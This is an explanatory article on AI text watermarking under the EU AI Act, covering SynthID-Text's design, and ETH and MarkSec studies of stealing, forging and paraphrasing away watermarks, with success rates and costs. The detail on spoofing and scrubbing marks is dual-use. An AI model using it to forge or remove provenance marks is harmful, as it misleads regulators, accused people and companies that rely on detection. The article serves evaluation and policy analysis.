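Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. A company can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the Commission, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. About 190 companies and organisations have signed, including Anthropic.

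The Code requires signatories to watermark any plain text longer than 200 tokens, although its drafters accept that detection may be less reliable at that length than in very long texts. Plain text cannot carry a signed label in its metadata as an image file can, so the watermark is the only mark the Code requires for it.

The Code covers both removal and forgery but sets no pass mark for either. A watermark must survive ordinary changes such as paraphrasing and repeated translation, as far as is technically feasible. Signatories must also test it against malicious copying, removal and modification, and measure whether they can detect that someone has altered a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". This wording fits tampering with an existing mark better than writing new text with stolen watermarking rules, but the list of attacks is open-ended. Each company decides which threats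 it considers plausible and can rely on its own tests until common benchmarks exist.

Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts until more reliable methods emerge. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, and so can some businesses that must check their own output. Most people therefore cannot test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

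The restriction makes forgery harder because a forger cannot check which attempts have worked. But a person accused of using Claude must also rely on someone else to run the check. The Code helps somewhat by requiring signatories to make each result available on request as a digitally signed file, with a time and a code that identifies the text.

### How SynthID-Text chooses tokens

A green-list watermark changes the model's scores. SynthID-Text leaves the scores alone and changes the random draw that follows. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*:

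1. A hash function combines the four preceding tokens with the secret key to make a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a random 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and chance settles ties. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

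Winning tokens tend to have more 1s than the half that chance would give. The detector rebuilds the numbers from the key and averages them over all tokens and rounds. DeepMind's experiments generally used 30 rounds. (That would take about a billion candidates, so in practice a formula gives the same odds without drawing them.)

For a single round, the formula is

new probability = p · (1 + g − G)

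where p is the token's original probability, g is its own 0 or 1, and G is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. In the earlier weather example, "mild" had a probability of 9%. If "mild" alone has a 1, its probability rises to 0.09 × 1.91, or 17%. If "sunny" and "cold" have 1s and "mild" has a 0, it falls to 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.8%. The average of the two is 9%, exactly what the model gave it. A green list with δ = 2 would give "mild" 42% in the first case and 1.3% in the other, an average of about 22%.

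With SynthID-Text, each token is as likely, averaged over random seeds, as it would be without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion. It should also make stealing harder, because the ETH attack relies partly on word counts pooled across many contexts. Increases in some contexts cancel decreases in others, so an attacker can learn very little from the pooled counts.

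But the cancelling requires many different seeds, and in practice a company uses the same key for many answers. With a fixed key, the same four tokens always produce the same seed. If "mild" has a 17% chance after a certain phrase today, it will have the same chance tomorrow, as long as the model's own probabilities don't change. An attacker who sees the phrase often enough can still learn the preference. Anthropic refers to "our key" in its public explanation and does not mention changing it.

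SynthID-Text also turns the watermark off at any step where the four-token context has already occurred in the answer. This is meant to stop the text from falling into loops, but it also limits what an attacker can learn by removing some of the repetition that stealing depends on.

### Testing the attack on SynthID-Text

In December 2024 the ETH group tried its attack on the new design, SynthID-Text, and reported the results in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024). They ran SynthID-Text on their own copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the stealing method from *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* without adapting it and judged the forgeries by the same standard as that paper. To find out which parts of SynthID-Text gave protection, they added them one at a time to a green-list watermark.

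| Watermark | Answers collected | Spoofing success |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, shorter context | 30,000 | 82% |
| Green list, four-token context | 30,000 | 15% |
| The same, with tournament sampling | 30,000 | 9% |
| Full SynthID-Text | 30,000 | 4% |
| Full SynthID-Text | 90,000 | 15% |

Most of the protection thus came from the longer context. It is unclear how much longer it was, because the post describes the starting point as a three-token scheme, but its spoofing and scrubbing figures match those the 2024 paper gave for KGW-Soft, which uses one token. Tournament sampling also helped, cutting the attack's success rate from 82% to 30% when the researchers added it to the shorter-context scheme. They suspect this is partly because their attack assumes that the watermark favours all green tokens equally.

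Collecting 90,000 answers would still cost only about $126 at the 2024 paper's prices. A 15% success rate is of limited use to a forger who cannot tell which attempts worked. A forger with access to a detector could check each attempt, and ten independent attempts would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one that passed. A second type of detector, which also learns what the company's own model typically writes, lowered the success rate to 5%, but it needs training data and gives a weaker statistical guarantee against false positives.

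The forgeries also left traces. Across 2,000 attempts to spoof SynthID-Text, the group's test for forged watermarks worked about as well as it had on green-list schemes, where it needed at least a thousand tokens to be reliable.

Removal was much easier than forgery. Without any stolen information, the paraphraser Dipper removed SynthID-Text from more than 90% of texts that averaged 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% for SelfHash. Using stolen rules raised the SynthID-Text rate to nearly 100%. SynthID-Text therefore fits the old trade-off, since its long context makes it hard to forge but easy to remove.

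The *MarkSec* benchmark of September 2026 found similar results for removal. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary language model to rewrite news-like web texts that carried SynthID-Text. The rewriting removed 81% to 97% of the marks the detector had found, depending on which of three small models had written the original text. Between 76% and 85% of all rewrites lost the mark and passed an automatic quality check.

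They also compared attackers with different capabilities, but only on green-list watermarks with a context of one or three tokens. Stealing the rules first did not help much with removal. The best stealing-based method beat ordinary paraphrasing in two of four settings, by 3 and 13 percentage points, and narrowly lost in the other two. The ETH method removed 75% to 88% of the marks, but only 41% to 53% of its rewrites both removed the mark and passed the quality check, compared with 59% to 80% for Dipper. Forgery requires stolen information. Nearly all of De-Mark's forgeries fooled the detector, but only about half did so with acceptable quality.

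Nobody appears to have published a stealing test on Gemini or Claude itself. The ETH group found no reliable evidence of a watermark in the version of Gemini 1.5 that developers use, which agreed with Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website carried one. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published its exact settings, so the results of even a careful test on a local model might not apply to Claude. Large commercial models also tend to put more probability on their most likely next word than small ones do, which leaves a weaker watermark to steal or detect.

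### What follows from a mark, or from its absence

A detected watermark proves that the model was involved in a text only if nobody can forge the mark and false positives are negligible. For a missing watermark to prove that no AI was used, the mark would have to be impossible to remove, strong enough to detect in every text, and present in every model the writer might have used.

The second conclusion fails even without an attacker. In the *MarkSec* tests on two of the models, the detector found SynthID-Text in 192 of 200 continuations of web pages, but in only 113 of 200 answers to a varied set of instructions. Anthropic warns that very short passages may show no mark, and that six of its older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes certain sampling settings. Claude's detector also can't detect another company's watermark, because it lacks the key. Signatories of the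 Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, but that won't help detect text from models that don't add a watermark.

The conclusion that a marked text involved the model is much stronger, but it depends on how common forgery is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts the model did not write are forgeries, and that they succeed 80% of the time, as in the 2024 experiments. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand will flag about 10 of the 9,900 ordinary texts and 80 of the forgeries. That is about 90 wrong results, compared with the 10 we would expect from the advertised rate.

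A stricter threshold does little to stop forgeries. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector would almost never flag an ordinary text, but 64% to 79% of the SelfHash forgeries still passed in the ETH tests. A watermark that is harder to forge helps more. At the 15% success rate for SynthID-Text, the 100 forgeries would add 15 wrong results to the 10 accidental ones, and at 4% they would add four.

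This example leaves out the texts the model did write, so it does not show that most flagged texts are forgeries. If it also included 1,000 genuine texts and the detector flagged 900 of them, the 90 wrong results would make up about 9% of all flagged texts. The share could be far higher or lower in a particular dispute, depending on who had a reason to forge.

### A student, a company and an author

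Claude's watermark in a student's essay is good evidence that Claude handled the text, but it can't show whether the student broke a rule. The mark could be forged, but few people would have the motive and the opportunity. A more likely innocent explanation is that the student wrote the essay in another language and had Claude translate it. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result carries a watermark, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms. Proofreading is less of a problem, because correcting a few commas involves very few choices that could carry the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same worry about press releases that people write themselves and have Claude tidy up or translate.

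Forgery matters much more when a harmful text carries a company's watermark. Someone who wants to embarrass the company has a clear motive to forge one, and a model that usually refuses such requests will have written few genuine examples. Suppose 10 genuine texts and 100 forgeries circulate. If the detector finds the watermark in nine of the genuine texts and 80 of the forgeries, about 90% of the marked texts are forged. Even if it finds the watermark in only 15 forgeries, they still outnumber the genuine texts. The company should test for traces of forgery and have an independent expert check the result.

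An author might also falsely claim that a genuine watermark was forged. The 2024 attack makes this claim possible, but it is often weak. If the author published the text under their own name, a forger would have had to change its wording before publication, and the author would have to explain why they did not notice. Earlier drafts could settle the matter. The claim is more believable if someone else released the text, as in a supposed leak. If the text is long, the company could also look for traces of forgery. Finding none would weaken the author's claim but not disprove it.

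Anthropic's stated limits cover the student's case well. Anthropic says that a mark shows only that Claude was likely involved at some point. It adds that Claude may not be the original author, that someone may have changed the text afterwards, and that a missing mark does not rule out AI. But neither of its two public explanations mentions forgery, the main issue in the company's and the author's cases. This omission matters because Dathathri and colleagues list "stealing, spoofing and scrubbing attacks" among the limitations of watermarks like SynthID-Text. Anthropic could fix it by adding a sentence to its help page.

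### Are text watermarks worth having?

Jovanović and colleagues ended their 2024 paper "overall optimistic" about watermarks but argued that making them truly robust would take more work. One argument for watermarks is that the alternatives have serious problems. Software that guesses from style whether AI wrote a text performs inconsistently, and Dathathri and colleagues note that it may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. The drafters of the EU Code judged such methods too immature to meet the Act's requirements. The owner of a watermark detector can at least set and test its false positive rate in advance.

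In a 2023 paper, Sadasivan and colleagues, including the University of Maryland computer scientist Soheil Feizi, gave an early warning that watermarks could be removed and forged. The results for SynthID-Text support the warning about removal more than the one about forgery.

Some critics object to watermarks even when they work. John Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, argues in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. The best evidence against a noticeable loss is a comparison of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02, and neither difference was statistically significant. These averages make a general decline in quality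 unlikely, though some individual sentences may still have come out worse.

A more practical objection is that people who want to hide their use of AI don't need to steal a watermark. They can have another model rewrite the text, or use an open model with no watermark. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, expects that rewriting with an unmarked model will remove Claude's watermark, perhaps with some loss of quality. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes it. The objection is largely right about scrubbing SynthID-Text, since Dipper alone succeeded more than 90% of the time. It doesn't apply to spoofing, because neither method can put Claude's watermark on text that Claude didn't produce.
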